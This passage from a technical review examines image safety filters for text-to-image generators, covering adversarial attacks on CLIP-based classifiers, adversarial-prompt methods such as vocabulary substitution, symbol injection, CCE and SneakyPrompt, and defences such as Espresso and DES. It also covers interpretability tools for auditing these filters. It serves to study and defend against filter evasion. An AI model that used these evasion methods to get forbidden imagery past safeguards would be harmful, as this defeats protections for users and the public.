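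The last row of the table shows the main version of PerspectiveVision, which Qu and colleagues made by fine-tuning LLaVA on their own labelled images. Under PGD, it kept 92.6 percent of its correct classifications on their test set and 88.6 percent on a separate set of generated images. If these figures are right, ordinary training on safety labels gave the model most of the robustness that the CLIP-based filters lack, even though LLaVA also uses CLIP to encode images.

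There are two reasons to doubt LLaVA's measured robustness. First, PGD left the original model's robust accuracy at 0.712, while DeepFool reduced it to 0.458 within the same pixel limit. PGD must therefore have missed a successful perturbation on roughly a quarter of the images, so its results overstate LLaVA's robustness. Second, an attack is harder to set up on a model that answers in words. The researchers steered the original model towards an answer such as "unsafe", but fine-tuning taught it to reply in a fixed format that begins differently. They describe the test of the fine-tuned model as following the same set-up and don't mention a new target. If they kept the old target, the attack was aiming at an answer that the model no longer gives.

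Qu and colleagues do not report an adaptive attack, which would take such changes into account. The 0.926 figure measures resistance to a standard attack, and a better-designed attack might lower it considerably.

Croce and colleagues took more care with their own defence. They trained a CLIP encoder φ so that small perturbations δ would barely move its embeddings away from those of the original encoder. For each training image x, the procedure finds the most damaging perturbation and then reduces the damage it causes:

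minimise over φ the largest value of |φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)|², with every entry of δ at most ε

In a check of this encoder's robustness on an image-similarity task, increasing the number of attack steps to 1,000 left robust accuracy unchanged at 74.3 percent. An attack that uses no gradients found no further failures. Much larger perturbations reduced the accuracy of such encoders to zero, as they should if the attack is working.

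They then built a simple detector that labels each image according to its nearest neighbour in a small labelled collection. With the new encoder, it caught 82.8 percent of perturbed unsafe images, against 4.2 percent with ordinary CLIP. Adding the LAION detector raised this to 91.0 percent. On unperturbed images, the new encoder increased false alarms from 4.6 to 7.8 percent. The attacker in this test knew the encoder but not the labelled collection. Full knowledge can make a large difference, as shown by the LAION detector's fall from 28.2 percent to zero.

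### Performance on other collections

A filter may also do worse on images from sources it wasn't trained on. Qu and colleagues trained a three-layer network, which they call a linear probe, on CLIP embeddings of 80 percent of their images. Its F1 score was 0.859 on the remaining 20 percent and 0.752 (0.771 in the revised paper) on five outside collections. The fine-tuned LLaVA's score fell much less, from 0.844 to 0.836.

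The probe's results varied widely across the five collections behind the outside score. Three of the collections appear to contain only unsafe images, so a program that called everything unsafe would score a perfect 1. The probe scored 0.954, 0.801 and 0.740 on these, which means it missed about 9, 33 and 41 percent of the images. On the two collections that also contain safe images, it scored 0.654 and 0.365. The 0.365 was on the collection used to train Q16, whose labels reflect people's moral judgements rather than a content policy, so some of the errors there may come from different definitions of "unsafe". GPT-4V scored only 0.532 on the same images.

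The revised paper adds two commercial filters, Google's SafeSearch and Microsoft's content filter, which scored 0.515 and 0.475 on the UnsafeBench test images. Labelling every image unsafe would probably have scored higher. But both products cover fewer categories than the test, so their low scores are partly due to the missing categories.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks mostly test vision-language models and include CLIP-based filters only as baselines, if at all. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced Q16 and NudeNet with a vision-language model as its judge because the older classifiers cover a fixed set of concepts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three tools with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion filter matched the labels 59.0 percent of the time, the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier 73.5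 percent and OpenAI's Moderation API 89.2 percent.

General-purpose models now do well without special training. They were two of the top three systems in *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of models that handle several media. The test also measures over-blocking, which may not show in a safety score. One small model scored 80.3 for safety but only 11.7 for avoiding false alarms. *SafeVision* reports that its guardrail was 91.3 percent accurate on 2,863 hand-labelled images, 15.5 points above GPT-4o, though the guardrail's developers also built the test.

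Newer classifiers' results still depend heavily on the test and the policy. ShieldGemma 2, an image moderation model from Google, had an F1 of 64.2 percent on UnsafeBench's sexual images according to its developers and 76.68 percent according to *KidsNanny* (2026). Differences in thresholds, prompts or image selection may explain the gap. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted generated images they considered harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 did not flag 55.5 percent of them. It checked only for sexual, violent and dangerous content, so some of the harms were probably outside its policy.

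Classifiers also disagree with one another. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four of them, including the Stable Diffusion filter, on 1.5 million real photographs. Each flagged between 0.94 and 3.38 percent, and together they flagged 6.1 percent. The four individual rates add up to only about 6.6 percent, so more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs were flagged by just one classifier. *No Safe Dose* concludes that the classifiers agree much more closely on real images than on synthetic ones, but their agreement on real images is mainly on photographs that none of them flagged. Different policies explain some of the disagreement, since the Stable Diffusion filter checks only for sexual content.

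*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines three classifiers' verdicts on users' requests and models' replies into five levels of risk, placing cases where the classifiers disagree in the middle. This avoids forcing doubtful cases into "safe" or "unsafe". However, the dataset includes only images whose CLIP similarity to a description of some harm exceeded 0.3. It therefore excludes harmful images that CLIP places far from every such description, which are the ones a CLIP-based filter is most likely to miss.

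### From a failure to its cause

A benchmark can measure how often a classifier fails on a given collection, and for which categories. A benchmark with matched images can also identify a change that alters the classifier's decision. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) uses pairs of safe and unsafe images with closely related content, and finds that vision-language models overfit to the policy they were trained on. Pairs like these rule out many accidental differences between safe and unsafe images, such as how dark the scene is.

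Benchmark tests show which images a classifier gets wrong, but not what happens inside it to cause the errors. Suppose a filter blocks a photograph of a nude but passes an oil painting of the same scene. The encoder may have represented the nudity more weakly in the painting. Or it may have represented the nudity just as strongly but added a large component for the painted style, which lowers the cosine similarity. Or the embedding may have been adequate, but a trained final layer had learned to treat paintings as safe. All three faults produce the same miss on the benchmark, but they need different remedies. The first needs a better encoder and the second needs a score that ignores style, while more paintings in the final layer's training data might fix the third. To choose the right remedy, an auditor has to measure how much of the embedding represents nudity and how much represents style.

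## Experiments with adversarial prompts

Someone who wants a forbidden picture from an online image generator usually controls only the prompt. That prompt may have to get past a prompt filter, then a generator whose developers have changed its weights or sampling so that it should no longer draw certain concepts, and finally an image filter.

If a service uses all three, the chance of a complete bypass is a product:

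P(bypass) = P(prompt passes) × P(picture shows forbidden content, given that the prompt passed) × P(picture passes, given that it shows forbidden content)

Experiments often estimate only one of these factors and call it the attack success rate. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, compare prompt filters with altered generators in a single table. They count every adversarial prompt that gets through most of the filters, but for the altered generators they count only pictures in which NudeNet detects nudity. A prompt that passes one of these filters and produces a harmless landscape therefore counts as a successful attack, although the same picture from an altered generator would not.

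An attack that almost always succeeds against one target can fail completely against another. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack called CCE, which teaches the generator's text encoder a new "word" for the forbidden concept. Its success rate for nudity was 92 to 100 percent against seven altered generators. The paper then adapted the attack to image filters and tested it on two, neither of which missed any nude pictures. The attack probably makes the content so prominent that an image filter easily finds it.

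### Two families of adversarial prompt

Qi and colleagues divide adversarial prompts into two families. In vocabulary substitution, the attacker replaces explicit terms with indirect ones, and the prompt still reads as ordinary language. In symbol injection, the attacker adds strings that mean little to a reader but that the text encoder embeds near the forbidden concept.

A list of banned words does little to stop symbol injection or vocabulary substitution. An embedding-based filter has an advantage against symbol injection because the strings are so unusual. Qi and colleagues found that the embeddings of these prompts were further from those of harmless prompts than the embeddings of any other kind of prompt they measured. Against their filter, symbol injection succeeded at most 1.12 percent of the time, compared with up to 5.48 percent for vocabulary substitution.

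CCE needs more access than either family because the attacker must add a word to the text encoder. A customer typing into a website cannot do that, and someone running the generator at home could delete the filter instead.

### Why the text and image encoders disagree

A prompt can lead to a nude picture without mentioning nudity. I2P, a collection of prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, contains many of this kind. *Disciplined Diffusion* attributes the nudity in its I2P examples to classical and painterly styles rather than explicit words. Such prompts give the text encoder little to detect, but the image encoder receives the finished picture. They are also difficult for altered generators, many of which depend on the prompt naming the concept. On I2P's nudity prompts, without any attack, the seven altered generators that Das and colleagues tested still produced the forbidden concept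 at rates of 57 to 87 percent.

The opposite disagreement can also occur when a prompt uses a sensitive word in a harmless sense. CLIP's training only ranks captions against one another, so a picture's embedding can still differ greatly from its caption's.

The encoders also have separate weaknesses. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP's text encoder so that changing one character in a sentence would barely move its embedding. Their method extends one that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024 for CLIP's image encoder. They then combined ordinary and robust encoders and measured accuracy on perturbed photographs and on news articles with one altered character:

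| Image encoder | Text encoder | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 0.0% | 44.7% |
| robust | ordinary | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| ordinary | robust | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| robust | robust | 46.0% | 63.2% |

Making one encoder robust did almost nothing for the other.

The experiments also tested image search by caption as a stand-in for a safety filter. Changing two characters in the caption reduced how often the ordinary model ranked the right picture first from 49.1 to 30.7 percent, and how often the robust model did so from 48.7 to 40.2 percent. The experiments did not include changes to whole words, because these often alter a sentence's meaning, so the results provide little evidence about vocabulary substitution.

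The effect of a robust text encoder on safety also depends on where it is used. It helps a prompt filter recognise misspelt requests for forbidden content, but it helps an image generator produce that content.

### Espresso

Espresso is an image filter built to resist adversarial prompts. The Stable Diffusion filter measures similarity only to forbidden concepts, whereas Espresso pairs each unacceptable concept with an acceptable one, such as "violence" with "peaceful" or "R2D2" with "robot". With v as the picture's embedding and cᵤ and cₐ as the embeddings of the two phrases, the rule is:

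block if cos(v, cᵤ) > cos(v, cₐ)

This is Q16's rule with chosen phrases in place of learned vectors. An attacker can move the embedding in any direction, but only movement along the line joining the two concepts can change the classification. Das and colleagues make a stronger claim, arguing that the rule restricts the attacker to moving the embedding along that line.

Espresso's rule has some protection against dilution because it compares two similarities. In the toy model, content at right angles to both phrases lengthens v and reduces both similarities by the same factor, so the larger one stays larger. The Stable Diffusion filter lacks this protection because its thresholds are fixed. Espresso is still vulnerable to dilution with the acceptable concept. For example, an image of a small act of violence in a large, peaceful landscape could be closer to "peaceful" than to "violence".

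The choice of acceptable phrase also affects false alarms. For nudity, Das and colleagues chose "clean" over "clothed" because "clothed" led the filter to block acceptable pictures with a little bare skin.

They then fine-tune CLIP on ten unacceptable and ten acceptable prompts, with one picture for each. If the acceptable concept is a broader category, as "robot" is for "R2D2", training pushes the text embeddings of the two sets apart. If the concepts are opposites, training also moves each picture closer to prompts of its own kind and further from the others.

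To check the effect of fine-tuning, they measured how much closer adversarial pictures were to the unacceptable phrase than to the acceptable one. For nudity, the gap widened from 10.28 to 16.82 (apparently in hundredths of cosine similarity). For Elon Musk, one of four real people among the concepts, it widened only from 2.67 to 2.71. Any protection the filter has on real people therefore comes mostly from something other than fine-tuning.

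### How well Espresso resisted attack

The main test covers eleven concepts: nudity, violence, five fictional characters or famous animals, and four celebrities. It measures CLIP accuracy, roughly the rate at which an unmodified copy of CLIP still assigns the final output to the unacceptable concept. A lower rate is better for the defender. The attacker has full access to a copy of the system, and Das and colleagues used adaptive attacks, meaning they modified their attacks to take the defence into account.

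Their headline figure of about 4 percent is the average under the adapted CCE attack. Nearly all of it comes from violence, where the figure is 40 percent. The other ten concepts average 0.3 percent. The three other attacks in this test average between about 7 and 9 percent.

CCE was highly effective against the altered generators, but it seems to have been a poor attack on this filter. With ordinary prompts, Espresso's average was 5.8 percent, and its figure for nudity was 15 percent. Under CCE, the nudity figure fell to zero, so an attacker would have done better to submit the original prompts. The average of the highest figures for each concept, with or without an attack, is about 12.5 percent, three times the headline figure.

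The judge is also a problem because it is an unmodified CLIP that compares each picture with the same two phrases as the filter, which is the rule Espresso used before fine-tuning. If a violent picture's embedding is closer to "peaceful", the filter may pass it and the judge may then record it as harmless. The measure is therefore likely to miss the bypasses to which this design is most vulnerable.

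Das and colleagues also compared Espresso with MultiHeaded, this time using the share of unacceptable pictures that each filter failed to block:

| Prompts | Filter | Nudity | Violence | Disturbing | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MultiHeaded | 39% | 90% | 89% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Espresso | 14% | 20% | 53% | 42% |
| Adapted CCE | MultiHeaded | 0% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted CCE | Espresso | 0% | 38% | 2% | 2% |
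| SneakyPrompt | MultiHeaded | 67% | 71% | 82% | 48% |
| SneakyPrompt | Espresso | 40% | 14% | 70% | 15% |

Espresso did at least as well in every column. But SneakyPrompt, an attack designed to evade filters, got past it 40 percent of the time for nudity and 70 percent for disturbing content. Those rates are a better guide to the filter's weaknesses than the 4 percent figure. Espresso also wrongly blocked more harmless pictures, 8 percent for violence and 6 percent for hateful content, compared with 1 percent for MultiHeaded.

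### What the certified bound covers

Das and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently small change to a picture's embedding cannot reverse a decision to block it. Let m be the amount by which the filter's confidence exceeds its threshold, and let τ be the factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities before turning them into probabilities. The verdict is certain to survive any change δ to the embedding v that satisfies:

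|δ| ≤ |v| × 2m / (τ + 2m)

The proof limits how quickly the confidence can change as the embedding v moves. A small step changes each of the two scaled similarities by at most τ/|v| times the length of the step, and each of those changes alters the confidence by at most a quarter as much, so the maximum rate is τ/(2|v|). The bound also accounts for v getting shorter as it moves, which increases that rate.

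The guaranteed bound is very small. CLIP's usual τ is 100, and with a threshold of 0.5, m cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound is at most 1/101 of the embedding's length. For the average embedding length of 17, this is at most 0.17. Das and colleagues report bounds below 0.15, while the distance between acceptable and unacceptable pictures was at least 7.

They call the bound loose, and at this threshold there is a simpler and exact answer. The boundary is flat, so the smallest change that can reverse the verdict is the perpendicular distance to it. If û denotes a phrase's embedding scaled to length 1, that distance is:

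d = |v · (ûᵤ − ûₐ)| / |ûᵤ − ûₐ|

Suppose v has length 17, the two similarities differ by 0.05, and the phrases have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. Then d is about 1.1, which is several times the certified figure but far below 7.

Even an exact bound would not cover adversarial prompts. The theorem assumes an attacker who can add noise directly to the embedding. Das and colleagues argue that a real attacker is weaker because they can only submit prompts. Such an attacker does have less access, but a new prompt produces a new picture, whose embedding may be much further from the original than the bound allows. The theorem does not cover tiny changes to pixels either, because they can cause a large change in a CLIP embedding.

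In one preliminary experiment, researchers perturbed pictures to evade the Espresso filter and then searched for prompts that would reproduce them. The generated pictures did not evade the filter, apparently because the generator did not reproduce the fine noise. This is some evidence, separate from the theorem, that pixel attacks are hard to carry out through a prompt.

### Moving unsafe prompts to safe places

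DES, the defence that Ahn and Jung propose, changes the generator's text encoder. An unsafe prompt still goes through, but its embedding now lies where a harmless prompt's would, so the generator draws something harmless. Training has three aims:

- It moves each unsafe prompt towards a target. To find the target, the method takes the safe training prompt whose embedding is least similar to the unsafe one, and subtracts some of the direction that represents nudity.
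- It keeps the embeddings of safe prompts close to their original positions.
- It moves the embedding of the nudity concept itself to that of an empty prompt, so that an attacker who extracts the concept gets nothing useful.

The training set contains 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, and training takes about 90 seconds for Stable Diffusion v1.5. On that model, DES reduced the average attack success rate from 78.04 to 0.52 percent. FLUX.1 is a newer generator with more than one text encoder, and its average attack success rate without a defence was 56.38 percent. The paper's abstract reports a rate of 9.47 percent with DES, but the four results in its table average 8.86 percent.

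These figures come from prompts that did not target DES. Ahn and Jung also ran four adaptive attacks with full access to the defended Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the average success rate rose to 6.47 percent. The most effective attack succeeded 18.31 percent of the time, about 35 times the headline rate. The same attack succeeded 95.78 percent of the time without a defence, so DES still greatly reduced its success.

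Defences from 2026 have had mixed results. *DiSCO (2026)* works on the prompt and leaves the generator unchanged. Across four sets of adversarial prompts, it reduced the average attack success rate from 67.1 to 46.2 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 40.7 to 22.1 percent on Flux. *Concept Removal Guidance (2026)* steers the generator while it makes the picture. It had the lowest attack success rate on five of six adversarial prompt sets, and on one of them the rate was 83 percent lower than with the best earlier defence. Both defences were tested on prompts collected from known attacks, and the DES results show how much the success rate can rise when the attacker targets the defence.

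### Comparing a prompt with a set of examples

*Disciplined Diffusion* tries to make a prompt filter harder to probe. When a filter compares a prompt with one forbidden concept at a time, an attacker only has to push a single number below a threshold. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, a small network first adjusts the CLIP text embedding to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The filter then classifies the prompt by its distances to the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest harmless ones, so an adversarial prompt has to resemble harmless prompts as well as avoid resembling harmful ones.

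To find the unsafe regions of a picture, the system generates a provisional version and adds noise to one patch at a time. It then blurs the patches where noise most reduces the similarity to the harmful examples. Because the system edits the picture instead of refusing, it doesn't give attackers the plain yes or no that some attacks rely on. But an attacker can still look at the picture and see whether the attempt worked.

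The test prompts came from earlier collections, so they do not show how the filter would fare against someone who knew its design. The results also conflict. On one set of SneakyPrompt prompts, the full system removed 99.5 percent of detected nudity in the main table but 92.8 percent in a later table. A version that blocked every flagged prompt removed only 74.5 percent, although the filter reportedly flagged about 99 percent of the SneakyPrompt prompts, and blocking that many should have removed nearly all the nudity.

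### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Most of these rates depend on another classifier, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the judge detects a share r of the forbidden pictures and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is s, the measured rate is:

measured rate = r × s + f × (1 − s)

With r = 0.6, f = 0 and a true rate of 10 percent, the measured rate is 6 percent. If a defence also changes the style of the pictures so that r falls to 0.3, the measured rate is 3 percent, although just as many attacks succeed. This is a real possibility with NudeNet, which was used to score the main DES and DiSCO results, because in Qu and colleagues' tests it made more mistakes as pictures looked more like oil paintings.

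Results also depend on how success is defined. Ahn and Jung used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images from the undefended Stable Diffusion v1.5. It found 851, of which 482 were feet, bellies and armpits. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models (2025)* counts only four of NudeNet's more explicit labels. Under that stricter definition, Ahn and Jung's count would fall to about 260.

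*Disciplined Diffusion* reports very different results from two detectors. The system removed 96.7 to 99.7 percent of exposed body parts, as measured by NudeNet. In a separate test, the Stable Diffusion filter still flagged the output of 14 to 24 percent of the adversarial prompts as harmful, depending on the prompt set and threshold. The results are not directly comparable because the first counts body parts and the second counts prompts, and some of the filter's flags may be false alarms. Blurring may also prevent NudeNet from detecting a body part while leaving enough of the scene for a CLIP-based filter to recognise.

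A second automatic judge helps expose such differences. Ahn and Jung used Q16 for violence, hate and other categories that NudeNet does not cover, and *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* repeated its nudity test with another classifier. But Q16 and the Stable Diffusion filter both use CLIP, so they may miss the same unsafe content as the CLIP-based defences they judge. People could label a random sample of the pictures, including those the judge marked as safe, to estimate r and f for each defence.

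## How an embedding and a filter's score are broken into features

The methods that break an embedding into parts all rewrite it as a sum. If x is a picture's embedding, the sum has this form:

x = f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + fₘnₘ + b + e

Each nⱼ is a feature, a direction of length 1 in the embedding space, and fⱼ is the strength of that feature in the picture. The dictionary is the full set of features. The offset b is the same for every picture, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the embedding that the other terms leave out.

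A dictionary usually holds far more directions than the embedding has numbers, so x can be written as many different sums. In a two-number space, suppose (1, 0) stands for "beach", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "dog on a beach". The embedding (3, 4) is then exactly 3 parts "beach" plus 4 parts "dog", but also exactly 5 parts "dog on a beach". The methods favour sparse sums, which use few features, on the assumption that any one picture shows only a few of the things a picture could show. A sparse sum is easier to read, but that doesn't prove that the encoder represents its features separately.

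### Sums of words

The simplest dictionary is a list of words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of web captions and embedded each with CLIP's text encoder. For each picture, SpLiCE then solves:

minimise |Cw − z|² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ), with every wⱼ at least 0

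Here z is the picture's embedding, the columns of C are the word embeddings (both after a centring step), and w holds the weight of each word. The first term penalises a poor match. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer words, and Bhalla and colleagues chose values that left 5 to 20 per picture. They ruled out negative weights because the opposite of a concept such as "tiger" has no clear meaning.

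SpLiCE needs no training and leaves CLIP unchanged, so an auditor could apply it to a filter already in use. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes it as an interpretation method rather than a classifier, because it lists concepts but makes no decision.

Both the method and the toy model of dilution assume that CLIP roughly adds up the contents of a picture. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing one picture in the top left of a blank image and another in the bottom right, then fitting the combined embedding with a weighted sum of the two separate ones. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the half each that the toy model would suggest. The fitted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the real embedding, which means it does not account for about 40 percent of the embedding's squared length.

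Embeddings rebuilt from SpLiCE's word lists gave zero-shot accuracy close to CLIP's own, but they were often no more similar to the original embeddings than ones built from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP also encodes non-semantic information, which words can't capture. That loss may not matter for describing a picture, but a safety filter computes its score from the whole embedding, including the part the words leave out.

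### The gap between text and image embeddings

CLIP's image and text encoders share a space, but their embeddings occupy different regions of it. In a standard set of captioned photographs, Bhalla and colleagues found that the average similarity was about 0.3 between the embeddings of two pictures or two captions, but close to zero between those of a picture and a caption. A sum of word embeddings with positive weights therefore can't reach the region where the picture embeddings lie.

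SpLiCE deals with this by centring the embeddings, which means subtracting the average picture embedding from each picture's embedding and the average word embedding from each word's. It then rescales the results to length 1. All the average similarities then fall to about zero. When Bhalla and colleagues left out centring, zero-shot accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions all got worse.

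The gap also helps explain why filters need such low thresholds. If the average similarity between pictures is 0.3, the mean of the picture embeddings has a squared length of 0.3, which leaves about 0.7 for what distinguishes individual pictures. The same holds for text. If the two means are at right angles to each other and to the rest of each embedding, a picture and a phrase with the same distinguishing content would score only about 0.7. Real matches score far lower, so the gap is only part of the explanation.

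A filter compares raw embeddings, so an auditor who uses SpLiCE has to undo the centring before explaining a score. The average picture embedding then serves as b. For embeddings of length 1, it adds the same amount to every picture's score, so it can't explain why the filter passes one picture and blocks another.

### Directions learned from data

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary instead of taking it from a word list. It first computes the feature strengths and then adds up the features:

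f = ReLU(W(x − b) + a)

x̂ = f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + fₘnₘ + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. Training adjusts W, a, b and the directions nⱼ over many embeddings to minimise:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The reconstruction error e is x − x̂. Because the penalty increases with feature strength, it also shrinks features that belong in the sum, which moves part of their contribution into e. A variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, but it then applies the same limit of k features to an image of a crowded street as to one of a plain wall.

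Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with many values of k (the number of features kept) at once, so that the strongest few features give a rough version of the embedding and the others add detail. They expanded CLIP's final embedding, the same vector that a filter receives, from 768 numbers into 6,144 features. On ImageNet pictures, the version they used for interpretation rebuilt embeddings with an average similarity of 0.997 to the originals.

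That accuracy comes with longer lists. About 17 percent of the features, or roughly a thousand, were active on a typical picture, compared with SpLiCE's 5 to 20 words. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the weak activations to reconstruction rather than meaning. Even so, hundreds of small contributions could together exceed the gap between a picture's score and the threshold.

Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.997 are about 0.077 apart, so replacing the original embedding with the rebuilt one could change a filter's score by up to 0.077. If the error pointed in a random direction, the change would typically be only about 0.003. Even with thresholds as low as the Stable Diffusion checker's, a change of 0.003 would matter only for borderline pictures, but one near 0.077 could reverse many verdicts. Errors on adversarially perturbed pictures may not be random, and a dictionary learned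 from ordinary captioned web images may lack features for rare kinds of harmful content.

A learned feature also has no name at first. To name the features, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each feature's direction with the CLIP embeddings of a vocabulary, chose the closest word and applied further checks. The feature they call "smile" has a similarity of 0.59 to that word, and the pictures and captions that activate it most show or mention smiling. Only 140 of the 6,144 features, about 2 percent, passed as valid named concepts. With this dictionary, an auditor could calculate the contribution of every feature but would have checked names for very few.

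### Reading the encoder's weights

SITH, short for Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads, examines the encoder rather than its output for a particular picture. CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches and processes them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between patches and into a summary position that becomes the final embedding. An attention pattern decides where a head copies from, and a matrix M decides what it copies. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, break M down with singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts. If t is the vector at a patch, then:

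tM = σ₁(t · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(t · u₂)v₂ + …

In each term, the head measures how much of the direction uᵢ is present in t, multiplies the result by a fixed strength σᵢ, and adds that much of the direction vᵢ to its output. One vᵢ might stand for "red" and another for "beach".

To name a direction, SITH projects it into CLIP's shared space, centres it as SpLiCE does, and builds a short list of concepts one at a time. With r as the part of the direction not yet explained, it gives each candidate concept g the score:

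r · g + λ × (average similarity of g to the concepts already chosen)

The first term favours concepts that explain what is still unexplained, and the second favours concepts that belong together. Gentile and colleagues analysed the last four layers of a large CLIP model, which contain 4,096 of these directions. For one head in the last layer, the list for the strongest direction was five phrases about red. When they replaced the last layer's directions with versions rebuilt from the concept lists, zero-shot accuracy hardly changed. The rebuilt directions were less faithful in the earlier layers, partly because those layers represent simpler visual properties and the concept list contains mostly higher-level ideas.

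Gentile and colleagues call the method fully data-free, which is slightly too strong, since the centring step uses an average over a large image dataset. It still requires no training, and its results don't depend on which pictures an auditor collects. However, it describes what a head can write rather than what the head wrote for a given picture, and it omits the other main component of each layer, the feed-forward network. An auditor can therefore use it to show that the encoder has a direction for weapons, which Gentile and colleagues use to suppress unsafe concepts, but not to explain why a filter blocked a particular photograph.

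### Training the embedding to be sparse

The methods so far explain an existing encoder, but Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a new one whose output entries are already features. They changed CLIP's training in two ways, widening the output from 768 numbers to 55,296 and adding a ReLU at the end so that no entry could be negative. In their two large models, only 0.66 and 0.47 percent of entries were active, or about 365 and 260 features per input.

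Sparsity did little harm to performance on most tasks. The sparse models averaged 75.6 and 75.1 percent zero-shot accuracy on six benchmarks, against 75.1 percent for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. Their wider output also adds 14 percent more parameters to the image encoder, which may account for some of this performance. They were worse at finding the right picture for a caption, ranking it first 43.7 and 41.8 percent of the time, against 45.5 percent for the ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly represent the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. If so, a filter built on such a model could be more likely to miss forbidden content in a corner of a larger scene.

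Sparse CLIP is attractive to an auditor because its embeddings need no decomposition step, so there is no reconstruction error. A picture's similarity to a concept is already a sum with one product per feature, divided by the lengths of the two embeddings. Every product is zero or positive, so no feature can cancel another, and a feature that the concept lacks can lower the score only by making the picture's embedding longer. However, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that what they learn from their sparse models does not directly transfer to existing models, so Sparse CLIP could be the basis for a new filter but could not be used to audit an existing one.

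### How researchers check the labels

| Method | What it needs | What it explains | How researchers checked its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | A word list and average embeddings | One picture's final embedding | Comparison with captions, user ratings, removal of a concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training on many embeddings | One picture's embedding, or activity in an earlier layer | Closest words, strongest pictures, changes in feature strength |
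| SITH | Encoder weights, a concept list and average embeddings | What an attention head can write for any picture | Language-model ratings, agreement with retrieved pictures |
| Sparse CLIP | Training a new CLIP model | One picture's embedding in that model | Agreement between the strongest words and strongest pictures |

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. In the SpLiCE user study, participants found its explanations more relevant to the picture and more informative than those of two other methods. But they saw only pictures that the model had classified correctly, and a person can find a list of words sensible without knowing whether the classifier relied on them. For SITH, a language model rated how well the concepts in each list belong together. SITH's scoring rule already favours concepts that belong together, so high ratings partly reflect that rule. A better check ranked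 pictures from a large dataset by their similarity to each direction and asked a vision-language model whether the top ones matched the label.

Qin and colleagues measured Clarity, the average similarity between pictures that activate the same feature. Their sparser model scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 for a published sparse autoencoder and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. But they calculated the similarities with ordinary CLIP, so a feature that groups pictures CLIP confuses with each other would still score well.

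A stricter approach tests whether a label predicts a feature's strength on further pictures. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted such a test from language models. They cut pictures into patches and had a model write a caption for each patch. They then gave a language model the captions and feature strengths for five pictures that strongly activated a feature, and it proposed a label. Using that label, a language model predicted the feature's strength on every patch of ten further pictures, half of which strongly activated the feature and half of which were chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

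Chiaburu and colleagues found that this score did not correlate with the usual measures of a good dictionary, such as sparsity, reconstruction accuracy and how close the features are to being at right angles, and that those measures did not correlate with one another. A dictionary can therefore do well on the usual measures and still have features that people can't interpret. Their experiments used three image encoders other than the original CLIP, with datasets of birds and everyday objects. The captions would be a weak point in safety work, because a captioning model that avoids describing explicit content would hide the features an auditor wants to name.

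### The limits of a chosen vocabulary

A method that names features with words can only use the words in its vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues removed captions marked as unsafe before compiling SpLiCE's vocabulary, so it has few if any words for much of what a safety filter is meant to detect. SpLiCE has to describe a forbidden picture with the closest words it has, so a filter that correctly detects nudity might appear to be responding to skin or swimwear.

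They also pruned the vocabulary until no two entries had a similarity above 0.9, which can remove important distinctions. For example, this rule would have treated one of the Stable Diffusion checker's hidden phrases, which concerned children, as a duplicate of the researchers' more general guess.

Gentile and colleagues call the removal of unsafe terms "a severe limitation" for interpretability work. They used ConceptNet, a multilingual general knowledge database that keeps such terms and has 1.35 million concepts. Directions rebuilt from ConceptNet were closer to the originals than those rebuilt from three smaller lists, however many concepts each reconstruction could use. But a longer list is also more likely to match a direction by accident. Random directions reconstructed embeddings about as well as SpLiCE's words did, so a close fit is poor evidence that a label is right.

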